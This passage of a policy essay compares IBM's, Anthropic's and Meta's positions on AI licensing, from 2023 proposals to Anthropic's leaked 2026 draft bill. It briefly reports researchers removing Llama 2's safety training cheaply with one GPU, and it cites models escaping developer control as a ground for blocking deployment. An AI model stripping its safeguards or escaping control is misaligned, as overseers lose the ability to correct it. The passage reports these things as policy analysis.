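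IBM had a commercial interest in opposing licences, though a less obvious one than Google's. It had no model in GPT-4's class, so a licence for such models would have had little direct effect on it. But a week before the hearing it had announced watsonx, a set of products for companies that use AI, including software for documenting models and tracking whether they comply with the rules. A law that made thousands of companies write impact assessments would have created customers for these products. IBM also planned to offer its clients open models from other developers, who might have struggled to get a licence.

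### Anthropic's pre-registration

In April 2023, Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST more money to work out how to measure AI systems. Its June submission to the NTIA, *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), went much further and recommended that the government "require pre-registration for large AI training runs". A summary on the company's website, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, used "establish" instead of "require", which would also fit a voluntary scheme.

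A developer would file confidentially with its home country's government before training began. The filing could include the model's size and type, total compute, expected completion date, a safety plan, procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the names of the people responsible. Anthropic considered 10^26 FLOP "a plausible bar for now".

A developer that has pre-registered can start training without waiting for approval, unlike an applicant for a licence. If the safety plan is too brief, an official can ask for a better one but can't delay the training. Under the "home country" rule, a Chinese developer would register with the Chinese government, and the US government would learn nothing from the registration.

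To see the difference, suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a hospital later wants to use the model to read scans.

| 2023 proposal | Before training | Before release | Before the hospital uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No special duty | No special duty | Expert risk assessment, under the medical regulator |
| IBM | No special duty | No special duty | Impact assessment and tests for bias |
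| Anthropic | File plans with the government | Testing by outside red teams | Some liability for the hospital |
| OpenAI, NTIA comment | Possibly a licence | Possibly a risk assessment | Rules specific to medicine |

Anthropic's best argument for proposing less than a licence was that nobody could yet test models well enough to decide who should get one. It wrote that many people outside the companies overestimated how mature AI evaluation was. One widely used test for social bias had taken eight researchers six months to build. Almost all skilled red-teamers worked inside the AI companies, so even outside auditors depended on the staff of the firms they were auditing. It was sensible to collect information first and let the government build its own expertise.

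Yet the same document contains something close to a licence. Once researchers had settled on a threshold of risk, Anthropic wanted to require every model to be evaluated against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment, and someone would "determine appropriate safeguards before allowing deployment". Anthropic did not specify who would decide, but if it was the government, the most dangerous models would need official permission. The company also suggested that the government explore a registry of advanced chips, on-site monitoring, and "safety verification" of large training runs, which would have brought the scheme closer to licensing.

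These proposals would have been cheap for Anthropic. Filling in a form costs very little compared with a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Compulsory red-teaming would have cost more, but Anthropic had been working with an outside evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, since November 2022, so competitors without such a partner would have had more work to do to comply. Anthropic also asked for antitrust guidance that would let AI developers cooperate on safety. That guidance could help the public, but it could also help a few large firms agree on terms that suited them.

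### Anthropic's draft bill of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments", with limits to prevent overreach. The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

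On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state AI laws.

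American merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who object have to persuade a court to stop it. This protects companies from arbitrary officials. Anthropic had recently lacked that protection when, in June, the Commerce Department sent a letter forcing it to withdraw two models without first proving anything to a judge.

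But the word "imminent" could make the power hard to use. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. A judge might well find the risk foreseeable but not imminent, and by the time the department found a plot, the model could have been on sale for months. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would also decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

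The draft relied on outside evaluators to find dangers, but it let the evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, would set standards for these evaluators and license them. Hashim did credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research.

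Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. If the draft also applied to export-control orders, it would certainly have protected the company from another letter like the one in June. But it would have protected Anthropic's competitors equally and added duties that Anthropic did not then have under federal law. The change since 2023 is still large. A developer whose safeguards fell short would then have had to wait for permission, but under the 2026 draft it could go ahead unless the government won in court.

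Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text only translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. On 7 December Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

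### Meta's case for open models

Meta had the most to lose from licensing, because a requirement that developers keep control of their weights would have ended its practice of releasing them. On 18 July 2023, a few months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, and let most businesses use them for free. Meta argued that openness made models safer because thousands of outside developers could test them, find problems and help fix them.

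Meta executives thought the fear of AI was premature. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, told the BBC that existing models were rather stupid and that the hype had run ahead of the technology. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He compared it to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they had been invented, and accused companies that asked for such rules of seeking regulatory capture.

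LeCun's comparison with the jet airliner works for the models of 2023, which Altman didn't want to license either, but it is less helpful for their successors. Governments could wait for the jet airliner because a crash destroys one plane and they can ground the rest, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

Outside testing does find flaws, but publishing a model's weights also lets users undo the fixes. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. Meta could reply, probably correctly, that Llama 2 wasn't capable enough for this to matter much. But that argument supports open release only up to some capability threshold, which is roughly what OpenAI was proposing.

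Open release also made commercial sense for Meta. It earned nearly all its money from advertising, so it could give away what OpenAI and Google were trying to sell, and benefit when outsiders improved the software around its models. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. This condition applied to only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's largest competitors.

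Meta has since become more cautious about openness but no more supportive of regulation. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which he said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Twelve days later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who still wanted Meta to decide which models were too dangerous to publish, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.
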